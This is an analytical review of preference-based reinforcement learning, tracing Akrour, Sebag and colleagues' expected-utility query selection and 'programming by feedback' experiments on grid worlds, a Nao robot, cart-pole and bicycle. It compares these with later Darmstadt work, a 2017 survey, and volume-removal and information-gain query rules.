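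They report that the error rate fell faster than linearly for the best-matched pair, with both bounds at ¼. They consider the first few demonstrations critical, because poor early runs lead to a poor utility estimate, which then leads to poor questions.

Akrour and colleagues republished this study in their 2014 paper, with a transition model that the learner estimated from 1,000 random steps. The robot needed about 30 answers to reach the goal, which they considered slow for 25 states. They blamed the behavioural representation, which doesn't show which states are adjacent, so the learner can't directly infer anything about a state's neighbours from the expert's liking for that state.

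The 2014 paper also makes the stronger claim that the number of errors rises with M_A whatever the expert's true competence. The published error curves don't support this. They cover four of the six combinations and show two values of M_A only at M_E = ¼. At M_E = ½ they include only M_A = 1. At M_E = 1 the study has only one setting, so no comparison is possible.

A more serious omission is that M_A was never below M_E, so no run tested a learner that overestimates its expert's reliability. This is the case in which the learner can eliminate the true w. An expert with M_E = 1 gets a comparison wrong 17% of the time at a margin of 0.3, but a learner with M_A = ¼ assigns such an error zero probability, so a single one eliminates the true w. Over ten such comparisons, the chance of at least one error is about 84%.

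In their 2013 talk, Sebag and colleagues concluded that a little caution is helpful, but not too much. The grid-world study supports the warning against too much caution, at least when the expert is competent. It doesn't show how little caution is safe, because every learner in it was at least as cautious as its expert's true error rate required.

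## 2014: Programming by feedback

At the 2014 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akrour and colleagues presented EUS and the 2013 noise model as parts of a new way to write programs. The programmer only judges whether each result the computer produces is better than the best so far, and stops when she is satisfied. She does not write instructions or supply examples of correct output.

On their poster, Akrour and colleagues place programming by feedback third in a short history of programming. In the 1970s, programmers worked from formal specifications, with tools such as theorem proving. In the 1990s, machine learning let them supply examples instead, as in pattern recognition. In the 2010s, the person and the computer interact. The dates are approximate, since Sebag (2015), in *Programmation*, counts a 1996 experiment on the taste of coffee among the interactive methods. Coffee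 illustrates the idea well because most people can say which of two cups they prefer without being able to specify the blend.

In *Learning with the human in the loop*, a 2015 talk, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer give three reasons for interaction: there may be no explicit specification, the goal may be incomplete, and the conditions in which the program runs may change. In the poster, the computer searches and the person judges, because the computer lacks knowledge and the person has limited computing power and memory.

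The person judging doesn't need to know how the program works, but someone still has to choose the features that describe a result and, in most of the 2014 experiments, collect data on how the robot responds to each action. The main question about the paper's findings is how much this preparation contributed to them.

### Solutions and demonstrations

Akrour and colleagues distinguish the solution space, which is the set of possible programs, from the demonstration space, which is the set of results a person can observe. For a robot, a solution is a policy θ and a demonstration is a run described by u, so this is the same distinction as in APRIL, with more general names. The terms would also apply to a set of rendering settings and the image they produce.

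The expert judges demonstrations, but she ultimately wants a solution. When she stops, the published algorithm returns a policy computed from the final belief, so she may receive one she has never seen in action.

Each question can take one of two forms. In the "oblivious" form, the computer shows two new demonstrations and the expert compares them. In the "non-oblivious" form, it shows one new demonstration and she compares it with her memory of the best so far. Thirty questions require 60 demonstrations in the oblivious form and 31 in the non-oblivious form.

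All the 2014 experiments use the non-oblivious form, which Akrour and colleagues consider easier for the person and faster to compute. But it relies more on the person's memory, and a wrong answer can rank a worse run first, as in APRIL. In the oblivious form, a wrong answer only distorts the belief. Akrour and colleagues left comparing the two forms to future work.

### The search for the next demonstration

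The learner wants the policy whose run, shown next to u*, has the highest EUS. APRIL scored each candidate with two weight vectors that depended on the candidate itself. The 2014 method turns the search into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with one fixed weight vector:

1. Draw a weight vector w₀ at random from the belief, and find the policy that scores highest under it.
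2. Take all the weight vectors under which this policy would beat u*, and average them in proportion to their probability.
3. Find the policy that scores highest under the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until EUS stops rising.
5. Start again from a different w₀, and in the end keep the policy with the highest EUS.

In the experiments, the learner ran the search from 10 starting points and each run converged in fewer than 10 rounds, so choosing one demonstration took at most about 100 policy searches. These searches take a lot of computation but don't involve the expert, and each can use any standard method for a known reward.

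A policy may produce a different run each time, so the search scores its average description, written ū. This underrates policies whose runs vary. In the earlier example, u* was (0.6, 0.4), a = (0.9, 0.1) had an EUS of 0.65, and c = (0.1, 0.9) had an EUS of 0.75. A policy that produces a and c equally often has a true EUS of 0.70. But its average description, (0.5, 0.5), has an EUS of 0.55, so the search would rank this policy below one that always produces a.

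The EUS of the average description is never higher than the true average EUS, because the expert can pick the better option separately for each run. The learner therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true average. Some bias against erratic policies may be welcome in a robot, and Akrour and colleagues proposed to make the variation between runs an explicit criterion later.

### Why EUS never falls

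Let ūᵢ be the average description of the policy found in round i, and let A be the set of weight vectors under which it beats u*. If p(w) is the probability of each weight vector, then

EUS(ūᵢ, u*) = Σ p(w)·(w·ūᵢ) over w in A + Σ p(w)·(w·u*) over w outside A

The proof that the next policy does at least as well has two steps:

1. *Replace ūᵢ with ūᵢ₊₁ in the first sum.* The search chose the new policy because it scores highest under the average of the weight vectors in A. The first sum is that score multiplied by the total probability of A, so it can't fall.
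2. *Let the expert choose again.* After the replacement, each w contributes either w·ūᵢ₊₁ or w·u*, depending on whether it was in A. In EUS(ūᵢ₊₁, u*), each w contributes whichever of the two is larger. No contribution falls, so the total can't fall either.

This is Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration with one of the two options fixed at u*. As in IBPS, the EUS here is the error-free version.

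The proof also assumes that each policy search finds a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the averaged weights. An approximate optimiser can fail to do this, but the learner can preserve the guarantee by keeping the old policy whenever the search finds nothing better.

EUS can still stop rising before it reaches the highest possible value. Suppose the expert values time in exactly one of three states, each equally likely to be the one. Time spent anywhere else is worth nothing. The best run so far is u* = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the robot has three other policies:

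- p = (0.6, 0.2, 0)
- q = (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- r = (0, 0, 1)

| State valued under w₀ | Policies found | EUS with u* |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | p, then q | 0.30, then 0.37 |
| State 2 | q | 0.37 |
| State 3 | r | 0.40 |

If w₀ puts its weight on state 1, the search first finds p. This policy beats u* for an expert who values state 1 or state 2, so the next average weights those two states equally. Under that average, q is better than p, and EUS rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

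The search stops there. An expert who values state 3 prefers u* to q, so her weight vector never enters the average, and r appears worthless to the remaining experts. The search finds r only if it starts from state 3. With 10 random starts, the chance of missing r is about 1.7%, but the risk would be higher if few starting points led to the best policy.

### A different optimiser for each task

For the grid world from the noise study, the learner used policy iteration, which alternates between computing state values and improving the policy. This method needs a finite list of states and a table of how actions lead from one state to another. The Nao task below has the same form, so the learner presumably used policy iteration there too.

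The angle of a pole or a bicycle varies continuously, so no such list exists. For the cart-pole task, the learner used least-squares policy iteration, which represents the value of each action as a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to recorded transitions.

In preliminary tests on the bicycle, the same method didn't produce a decent controller from the learned utility. Akrour and colleagues blame the fitting, which keeps the average squared error small, while the quality of the resulting policy depends on the largest error. They switched to CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that had served as a baseline for APRIL, to search the 210 weights of a neural network. In the APRIL tests, the expert had to judge each of its candidates, but here CMA-ES could use the learned utility to score many candidates in a simulator, and the expert saw only the result.

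The failure calls into question the promise that a person need only judge. Accurate answers produce a useful program only if an optimiser can find one with a high learned score, and someone who knows nothing about optimisation couldn't have diagnosed the problem or chosen CMA-ES instead.

### Teaching a humanoid to raise its hand

Akrour and colleagues trained the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. The robot had three actions, always started in the same posture, and took 10 steps per demonstration. The learner estimated the transitions from 1,000 random steps.

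Over five runs, the robot needed an average of 10 answers to reach the target with 13 states and 24 answers with 20 states.

The 20-state task was harder than the 13-state task because it has seven more states and its target takes longer to reach. In the 13-state version, the shortest route to the target takes five of a demonstration's 10 actions, so the robot can spend the other half there. In the 20-state version, the shortest route takes all 10 actions. Only a flawless run reaches the target, and it ends on arrival, so the target barely appears in the run's description. The experiment can't separate the effect of the longer route from that of the extra states.

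The learner had needed about 30 answers for the grid world's 25 states, so across the three discrete tasks it needed roughly one answer per state. This fits Akrour and colleagues' complaint that describing a behaviour by the share of time spent in each state hides which states are adjacent. It also suggests that a few dozen answers would not be enough for a much larger set of states unless the description carried more information.

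The paper doesn't specify who judged the Nao. The authors wrote on the poster that all experts, themselves included, made mistakes, which suggests that they did at least some of the judging. They concluded that people can teach simple behaviours in minutes, and proposed grasping a soft plastic glass as a harder test. The Nao would have to use its camera in place of a sense of touch, and the expert would also have to judge the grip by sight.

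### Two answers for the cart-pole, fifteen for the bicycle

In the cart-pole task, the robot moves a cart to keep a pole upright on it. The simulated expert preferred whichever attempt lasted longer, up to 3,000 steps, with errors added according to the noise model. On average over 48 runs, the learner solved the task after two answers in all six combinations of the expert's noise bound and the learner's assumption about it.

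Much of this speed comes from how each run is described. The description has nine coordinates, each measuring how much time the pole spends near a particular combination of angle and angular velocity. One of these combinations is the balanced pole, so the learner only had to find out that time spent there was good, and it did give that coordinate the highest weight.

Two answers also carry very little information, since there are only four possible pairs and random answers would match the expert's a quarter of the time. The poster's plot starts at 0.65 on the vertical axis, where 1 means balance throughout the run, so the average policy was apparently keeping the pole balanced for about two thirds of the run from the first query. The lack of any effect from noise is therefore better evidence that the task was easy than that the learner was robust.

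The bicycle task is a stronger result. The controller receives the angle and angular velocity of the frame and the handlebars, and sets how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. It has to keep the bicycle from falling for 30,000 steps. The learner needed 15 answers on average over 21 runs. The network had 210 weights, but the answers only had to determine a score good enough for CMA-ES to optimise in the simulator.

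Most controllers either fell within 300 steps or kept the bicycle upright until the end. The expert's important comparisons were therefore between a fall and a complete ride, which are easy to tell apart.

### Was the comparison with Wilson fair?

Akrour and colleagues supported their claim that a handful of answers is enough by comparing their counts with those of an earlier Bayesian method. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had used that method to train controllers for both tasks in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their learner maintains a probability distribution over the target policy itself. It shows the expert two short clips that start from the same state, and she picks the one closer to what the target policy would have done. The learner favours pairs of clips from policies that disagree, or pairs whose comparison should change the distribution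 the most.

Neither group ran the other's algorithm, so the comparison is between two papers with different set-ups:

| | Cart-pole, Wilson | Cart-pole, 2014 | Bicycle, Wilson | Bicycle, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | about 15 | 2 | about 20 | 15 |
| Numbers in the state | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Shown per answer | two clips of 10 or 20 steps | one run of up to 3,000 steps | two clips of 300 steps | one run of up to 30,000 steps |
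| Most steps watched in total | 600 | 9,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 |

Wilson's cart-pole task was harder than the 2014 version because the controller also had to keep the cart near the middle of its track, and an episode ended if the cart crossed its boundary. The 2014 version uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the cart's position doesn't matter. Part of the drop from 15 answers to 2 must come from this simpler task and from the coordinate placed at the balance point.

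On the bicycle task, Akrour and colleagues point out that they needed fewer answers than Wilson, even though Wilson's controller chose among only five actions. But continuous actions aren't clearly a disadvantage. They leave more to search through, but they also allow small corrections, which Wilson's controller couldn't make because it could only push at full strength or do nothing.

"Programming by Feedback" attributes its advantage over Wilson's method to having fewer parameters to learn. Wilson's policy has 100, from 20 features for each of five actions, while a score on behaviour needs only 20. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the 2011 maze results, but the bicycle comparison can't confirm it because the actions, the clips and the optimiser also differ.

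The effort of giving one answer depends on the length of the clips. Wilson and colleagues chose short clips because they are easier for a person to assess, and note that 300 steps of cycling last only a few seconds. At that rate, a full ride of 30,000 steps lasts several minutes. A fall would end a run early, so the expert would usually watch far less than the maximum in the table. Even so, a person might well prefer judging 20 pairs of clips to judging 15 rides.

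Long runs let the expert judge the final outcome without imagining how a clip would have continued. Short clips also work only if they start from an informative state. From most states, the bicycle is already falling and no policy can save it, so Wilson and colleagues drew starting states close to balance. Akrour and colleagues object that this requires considerable knowledge of the task. The objection is fair, but they used the same kind of knowledge when they placed a cart-pole feature at the balance point.

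The bicycle task is also a poor test of how well a learner chooses its questions. Wilson and colleagues found that random queries did almost as well on it as chosen ones. On the mountain car task, matching 50 chosen queries took more than 500 random ones. That task would have been a better test, but the 2014 experiments did not include it.

As in 2012, Akrour and colleagues left it to later work to find which parts of a long run had caused a bad judgement. They now added that the robot could ask the person, for instance, whether she disliked its dancing or its running.

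### "Low noise" on the bicycle

Akrour and colleagues describe the bicycle result as the low-noise setting, with the noise bound M equal to 1 for both the expert and the learner. This is puzzling because M = 1 was the noisiest setting in the grid world.

The label could still describe the effect of the noise correctly, because M only has meaning relative to differences in utility. The paper defines the bicycle's utility as 1 minus the average squared angle, which would put a well-balanced ride close to 1, but the plotted scale only runs from −1.2 to 0.2. If the plotted scale is the relevant one, a quick fall and a complete ride could differ by around 1, and an expert with M = 1 would almost never confuse them. She would often misjudge two complete rides, but those mistakes would matter little.

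Akrour and colleagues add that performance declines gradually as noise increases. They published a bicycle curve only for M = 1, so readers can't check this.

### Learning from bad behaviour

Akrour defended his doctoral thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, on 30 September 2014. The committee included Fürnkranz and Viappiani, whose work had supplied an alternative framework and the theory behind EUS. According to the Intelligent Autonomous Systems group's *Riad Akrour* page, his doctoral work aimed to let people without training teach robots new tasks. The robot experiments published by then hadn't tested this, since the authors themselves had trained the e-puck and the Nao paper reports no untrained teachers.

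In December 2014, Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag did away with the comparisons in a workshop paper that has the same main title, *Direct Value Learning*, as the paper by Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues. Their method relies on the observation that bad behaviour is usually much easier to produce than good behaviour. The expert only has to identify a way of acting that makes things steadily worse.

If she knows the target state, the robot can start there and repeat one action. For example, a car that starts at the top of the hill in neutral rolls down, away from the target. If she doesn't know the target, the robot can start in a random state and act at random. Either way, the learner assumes that each state in the sequence is worse than the one before. It fits a function U that ranks the states accordingly, using a ranking support vector machine as in 2011.

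U serves as a value function, so the robot can choose the action that leads to the highest-ranked next state. Only the order of the states matters, at least when each action has a predictable result, so doubling or squaring a set of positive values would not change the robot's choices. If the robot can't predict where an action leads, the learner has to rank state-action pairs instead, which requires recorded transitions.

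On the mountain car, a single sequence of 1,000 steps was enough to learn a good policy, but only at moderate friction, where the method clearly outperformed SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. With very little friction, SARSA did better. A car that rolls down then keeps nearly all its energy and could roll back up, so the method's assumption that later states are worse fails.

In the bicycle task, the learner trained on 20 random sequences of five states each. With a known model of the bicycle and a search two steps ahead, it kept the bicycle upright for 30,000 steps in all 100 runs. Without a model, it needed 5,000 pairs of recorded transitions to do as well.

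This result makes the 15 answers in the earlier bicycle experiment less impressive. The assumption that random riding makes things worse is also human knowledge, but this one obvious assumption was enough to replace all the expert's judgements. Programming by feedback is supposed to help with goals that people can recognise but can't state, and people can easily state the goal of keeping a bicycle upright.

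## 2014 to 2017: Outside comparisons and what the query counts measured

In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) of the Technische Universität Darmstadt kept the learned score from programming by feedback but dropped its carefully chosen questions. They adapted the score from the 2012 and 2014 algorithms because they considered these among the most efficient then known. They objected that the 2014 learner needs a simulator or a stock of recorded transitions before it can choose a question, and that both may be hard to obtain for a robot whose states and actions vary continuously.

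### A learner that explores at random

The Darmstadt learner alternates between collecting data and making preference queries. In each round, the robot makes 10 runs with its current policy. The learner selects the run with the highest estimated utility and requests a comparison with the best run so far. It then refits its utility estimate and improves the policy, using every transition the robot has recorded.

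The policy gives each action a probability, so the 10 runs differ from one another. This variation is the learner's only source of new behaviour, and it has no criterion like EUS. If the policy settled on one action per state too early, the runs would all look alike and the answers would teach the learner nothing. The learner therefore limits how much the policy can change in one round. The new probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

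(old probability) · exp( Q(s, a) / η )

where Q(s, a) is the utility the robot can expect after taking that action. Suppose two actions are equally likely and their Q values differ by 2. With η = 2, the better action rises from 50% to 73%. With η = 0.5, it rises to 98%. The learner sets η so that the overall change, measured by relative entropy, stays below a fixed bound.

Wirth and colleagues fitted the score in two ways. The simpler one is a linear program that keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximizes the sum of the preference margins, counting a margin in the wrong direction double. The other is Bayesian, like IBPS, but with a different model of the answers:

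P(answer | w) = (n−1)/n · [1 if w agrees with the answer, otherwise 0] + 1/n · 1/(1 + e^(−m·d))

Here n is the number of answers so far, d is the margin under w in favour of the run the expert chose, and m is a constant.

With 20 answers, a weight vector that barely agrees with an answer gives that answer a probability of 0.975, and one that barely disagrees gives it 0.025. An answer on a near-tie therefore shifts the odds between the two vectors by a factor of 39, whereas under IBPS it would hardly shift them. If the vectors disagree strongly, with m·d at +3 and −3, the factor is about 420. Because the factor is always finite, the expert's true w keeps some probability after a gross error, whereas IBPS would rule it out. The Darmstadt model thus penalises mistakes on near-ties, probably the most common kind, more than IBPS does, and penalises rare gross errors less. Neither property affected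 the results, because Wirth and colleagues computed every answer from the true reward and left noisy answers to later work.

### What the 2016 experiments compared

Three of the four tasks have continuous states and actions. The learner asked one question per round and one extra in the first round, which gives these totals:

| Task | Answers | Robot runs | Steps per run | Most steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
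| Bicycle | 26 | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 41 | 400 | 60 | 24,000 |
| Acrobot | 16 | 150 | 500 | 75,000 |

The acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip up to a target height. After 15 rounds, the median policy scored −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier preference-based algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz. Random policies rarely reach the target within 500 steps, so the expert has no preference in most early pairs. Wirth and colleagues made sure that every run produced a preference within its first three rounds.

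The Darmstadt researchers didn't compare their bicycle results with those of Akrour and colleagues, because the two groups' learners used different kinds of policy and only one required a simulator. The only direct comparison is on the 25-state grid world from 2014, where the Darmstadt learner did better.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Wirth and colleagues, who thanked Akrour for his help, plotted results that Akrour and colleagues had obtained instead of independently rerunning the 2014 algorithm. The curves also stop at 25 answers, while the 2014 learner needed about 30 to reach the goal. In the published 2014 grid-world runs, the simulated expert made errors. If the plotted curve comes from those runs, only the older algorithm received wrong answers.

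Wirth and colleagues concluded that complex directed exploration might be unnecessary if the learner can control its random exploration well. If they are right, this would undermine the case for EUS. But the two grid-world learners differ in how they fit the score, improve the policy and choose questions, so the result can't show which difference mattered. A direct test would add EUS to the Darmstadt learner and change nothing else.

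The experiments give better evidence about how to fit the score. The linear program did best on the grid world and about as well as the Bayesian average on the bicycle. On the pendulum, it improved fastest at first, but a version using the single most likely weight vector overtook it. Each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling the belief took between 80 and 150 seconds. In these experiments, a belief over w therefore improved little on a good single estimate. However, this learner never used the belief to choose a question, the step for which the 2013 and 2014 algorithms most needed it.

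### The survey's verdict

A year later, Akrour and the Darmstadt group reviewed the field in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). The survey reports that good algorithms typically needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on the standard small problems, such as the mountain car and the bicycle. Most of the counts from 2012 to 2014 fall in this range, which supports the claim that a few dozen answers are enough for such problems but also means that low counts were not unique to learners that maximize EUS.

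The survey doesn't rank the algorithms. Wirth and colleagues conclude that a satisfactory comparison was not yet possible, because research groups used different noise levels, features and action limits even for tasks with the same name. They also knew of no exhaustive comparison of the criteria for choosing questions. The closest was a test in which Wilson and colleagues compared two criteria of their own.

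The survey is more favourable to directed exploration than the 2016 paper is. It lists better ways of exploring the expert's preferences among the field's most important needs, because they could reduce the number of answers required. It also describes a drawback of the 2014 approach, which optimizes its criterion fully before each question. Doing so usually reduces the number of questions, but early in training the criterion is based on very few answers, so the robot may use many runs optimizing it when it is still poor. The 2011 and 2012 algorithms waste fewer runs because they stop each search early and ask again.

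One example in the survey shows that a learner with few features can still need many preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz had trained a chess program from the annotations in game databases, using a score with only 15 features, about as many as the e-puck had. Their best results took 2.12 million preferences. The chess score had to rank positions from all kinds of games, whereas the e-puck only had to find one good behaviour from one starting place. The chess annotations were also noisy and not chosen by the learner.

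### The headline counts side by side

The numbers that Akrour and colleagues reported count different things:

| Task | Count | What one query was | Who answered | Runs | Features given | What the robot did unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2011 | 39 | rank a new run among all earlier ones | program, no errors | 41 | none by hand; under 1,000 states found in the log | 70 trial runs per query |
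| Cancer treatment, 2012 | 15 | compare a new run with the best so far | program, no errors | 101 | states found by clustering | policy search, 11 simulated runs per candidate |
| Mountain car, 2012 | 15 | same | program, no errors | 101 | states found by clustering | policy search in simulation |
| E-puck docking, 2013 | 5 | same, with "neither" allowed | the authors | 5 | 16 hand-made states and a transition table | no trial runs, only computation |
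| Grid world, 2014 | about 30 | compare a new run with the best so far | program, with errors | 21 per setting | 25 grid cells | 1,000 random steps, then computation |
| Nao, 2014 | 10 or 24 | same | not stated | 5 | 13 or 20 states | 1,000 random steps, then computation |
| Cart-pole, 2014 | 2 | same | program, with errors | 48 per setting | 9 coordinates, one at the balance point | computation on recorded transitions |
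| Bicycle, 2014 | 15 | same | program, with errors | 21 | a score with 20 weights | policy search in a simulator |

People probably supplied the answers in only two of these rows. The five e-puck runs took 25 answers, and the Nao tasks took about 170 if each had its own five runs. People therefore gave roughly 200 answers in this line of work, while the simulated expert ranked about 1,600 demonstrations in the maze alone. In his 2024 talk, Akrour acknowledged that research in the field had mostly used simulated users. He considered this understandable because it makes experiments reproducible, but added that little was known about how well simulated users match real ones.

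Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), working outside the group, raised an early objection in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm* that describing each trajectory by features captures important background knowledge about the task. This applies well to the e-puck and the cart-pole, where a person placed the features, but less to the maze, where the learner built its description from the robot's own log and the person only set ε.

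Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoid features by comparing policies directly. They run each pair of policies and count how often one policy's runs beat the other's. According to the survey, this method needs many answers because an answer about one pair of policies gives the learner no information about any other pair. With a feature-based score, a single answer can change the estimates for policies that the expert has never seen.

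### How much the answers could tell the learner

A full ranking of 39 runs can carry 154 bits, so a person who built it from yes-or-no comparisons would need at least 154 of them on average if every order were equally likely. She would need fewer if most new runs landed near the top of the ranking or if she declared many ties.

In the maze, the expert-only search needed 140 demonstrations, but a search that keeps only its best candidate requires one comparison for each run after the first, or 139 in all. The learned score therefore saved the expert from watching about a hundred runs, but it may not have reduced the number of comparisons. According to the survey, a ranking contains more information than a single preference, but it isn't clear that a person can supply the extra information reliably. The expert in the maze was simulated and could do so.

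Fifteen comparisons with the best run so far yield 15 bits only if both answers are equally likely each time. If the runs arrive in random order of quality, the second run beats the first half the time, but the sixteenth has only a 1 in 16 chance of beating all of the previous fifteen. "Worse" becomes the expected answer and gives little information, so the 15 comparisons yield about 8.5 bits in total. Active choice can recover some of the difference by showing runs that have a real chance of winning.

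In the e-puck test, five yes-or-no answers could have separated at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. The expert could also answer "neither", which raises the limit to 3⁵ = 243 cases, or about 8 bits. Singling out one of the 5¹⁶ possible policies would take about 37 bits, so the answers can't have selected the policy by themselves.

The learner got the rest of what it needed from the features, the weighted sum and the transition table. Suppose the expert cares about only one of the 16 states. Finding out which one takes four yes-or-no answers, since 2⁴ = 16. The learner can then use the transition table to compute the best action in every state without more questions. The actual learner didn't know that there was a single goal, but the example shows why five answers could be enough once it had the table.

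The same yardstick gives mixed results elsewhere:

| Task | States or coordinates | Bits needed to name one | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 9 | 3.2 | 2 |
| E-puck | 16 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Nao, smaller task | 13 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Nao, larger task | 20 | 4.3 | 24 |
| Grid world | 25 | 4.6 | about 30 |

Two answers can't identify one coordinate out of nine, so many of the weight vectors that the cart-pole learner considered must have produced a balancing policy. In the grid world and the larger Nao task, the learner used about six times as many answers as the yardstick requires. Those counts aren't suspiciously low, because the problems were small and the learner still asked many more questions than a well-informed person would have needed. It needed more partly because it allowed for errors and couldn't ask directly about a state.

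### What the robot did between questions

The query count for the maze leaves out the robot's trial runs. With 70 trial runs before each new demonstration and a 20-round search for the first two, the robot made about 2,700 runs of up to 2,000 steps each, or up to about 5.4 million steps in total.

Akrour and colleagues ran all of this in a simulator. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would have to drive for about six days without a break to complete the same runs. The expert would watch 39 of them, which would take a little over two hours.

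At the same speed, she would watch for nearly eight hours with the expert-only search, but the robot would make only 140 runs. The learned score therefore saved 101 demonstrations but required about 2,600 extra robot runs, or about 26 for each demonstration saved. The two-robot task required only about three extra runs per demonstration saved, because the learner tried only 35 candidates per demonstration and needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as the expert-only search.

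The number of simulated patients APRIL needed is harder to calculate, because Akrour and colleagues don't report how many candidates it tried between questions in the cancer task. If it tried 70 per question, as in the maze, it would have needed more than 11,000 simulated patients for 15 answers.

The later experiments replaced most trial runs with prior data or a model. In the bicycle task, the learner still searched in a simulator. It ran up to about 100 policy searches per question, so getting its 15 answers could take about 1,500 searches. According to the survey, it is unrealistic in many situations to collect enough samples in advance, as one version of the 2014 algorithm requires.

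The Darmstadt learner needed 10 robot runs per question and no model, and it could reuse every transition whenever the score changed. The survey names it as the exception among model-free methods, most of which can't reuse their data. Reuse is therefore a clearer contribution of the 2016 paper than its claim about exploration, because the saving in robot runs doesn't depend on the disputed grid-world comparison.

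### Whose time was scarce

Akrour and colleagues never presented the number of answers as a measure of all the work involved in learning. In 2011 they set out to keep both human labour and computation within reasonable limits, but they gave a numerical limit only for the rankings. The introduction to their 2014 paper places the work alongside Hoos's proposal to replace human labour with computation. From this point of view, the 70 trial runs between demonstrations are part of the method's design, because they spare a person from watching the poor candidates.

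It makes sense to report answers separately from robot time, because a person gets tired and makes mistakes, whereas a simulator can run overnight. Wirth and colleagues make the same distinction in the survey. They criticise algorithms that query the expert about every trajectory, because a human answer can be much harder to obtain than a robot run. By that standard, the early Paris algorithms used their resources sensibly, even when the totals were large.

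The argument is strongest when the trial runs are simulated, but the 2011 work was meant for robots without a usable simulator. The survey notes that methods that search policy parameters directly often assume a simulator because they need so many runs. On a physical robot, those runs can also cause damage. According to the survey, preference-based methods could not yet guarantee a limit on how badly a policy would perform. In the cancer task, trying candidates on real patients would be unacceptable.

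Trial runs may also require human labour. Most of these algorithms compare runs that start from the same state, and in the maze the robot always started from the same place. A simulator can put it back instantly, but a physical robot would have to return to the start about 2,700 times, by itself or with help. In the e-puck sessions, the person who judged each run also put the robot back.

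## Choosing queries since 2017

Since 2017, work on choosing comparisons has gone in two directions. Some roboticists kept scoring behaviours with a weighted sum of a few features and tried new rules for choosing which pair to compare. Other researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent more complicated goals, but they largely stopped generating behaviours specifically to ask about them.

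### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal for robot learning in 2017. The learner keeps a belief over w, and when the expert picks x it multiplies the probability of each w by P(x | w). Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than one. The missing part is the volume removed, and its average over the two possible answers is

volume removed({x, y}) = 1 − P(x)² − P(y)²

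P(x) is the probability that the expert will pick x, averaged over the learner's belief. The formula reaches its maximum of ½ when both answers are equally likely under that belief. If the expert makes no errors, the answer to such a question eliminates half of the candidates.

With a real expert, the rule has a serious flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same run twice also reaches the maximum. The expert can only guess, so her answer halves the probability of every w, and rescaling restores the old belief. One line of their proof squares the probabilities before averaging over w, while the formula they optimise squares the average. The upper limit of ½ holds either way.

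Nearly identical runs cause the same problem. If the speed at which someone wants a robot to reach for a plate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. The rule still worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. The search could settle on a pair that didn't score highest under the formula but was more informative.

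### Information gain and easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues proposed to maximize the information gain instead, which is the average number of bits that the answer provides about w:

I(answer; w) = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will say, and the second is the expert's own uncertainty, averaged over the learner's belief. A good question is therefore one the expert can answer with confidence but whose answer the learner can't predict. Comparing two identical runs gives one bit for both terms, so the information gain is zero.

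The example with two value systems shows how these rules differ from EUS. The column with errors uses the 2013 noise model with M = 1:

| Pair shown | Volume removed | Information gain, no errors | Information gain, with errors | EUS, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u* twice | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| {b, u*} | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.55 |
| {a, u*} | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.34 bits | 0.65 |
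| {c, u*} | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.61 bits | 0.75 |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.91 bits | 0.90 |

Volume removal can't rank these pairs. If the learner assumes that the expert makes no errors, information gain rejects only the pair that repeats a run, because every other pair reveals exactly which state she values. If the learner allows for errors, information gain ranks the pairs in the same order as EUS. Information gain favours {a, c} because the two runs are easy to tell apart, while EUS favours it because one of them will suit the expert.

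The two rules can therefore disagree. Suppose the robot can also spend time in a third state that nobody values. Behaviour d spends 60% of its time in state 1 and the rest in the third state, and e does the same with state 2. With errors, {d, e} provides 0.73 bits and {c, u*} only 0.61, but without errors {d, e} has an EUS of 0.60, against 0.75 for {c, u*}. Choosing by information gain thus selects the pair with the lower EUS. {d, e} also has a slightly higher EPU (0.86 against 0.84), so its lower EUS matters only if the expert has to keep one of the behaviours she has seen, and not if the learner computes a new policy after her last answer.

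Information gain can find plans that EUS misses. In the earlier example with four value systems, EUS began by comparing the safe behaviour with a specialised one. That comparison provides only 0.81 bits, because the expert picks the safe behaviour three times out of four. Comparing the two broad behaviours provides a full bit, so information gain selects that comparison and reaches a utility of 1 after two questions, while EUS reaches 0.85.

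Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule with 15 people who judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 who judged a real Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. In each task, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

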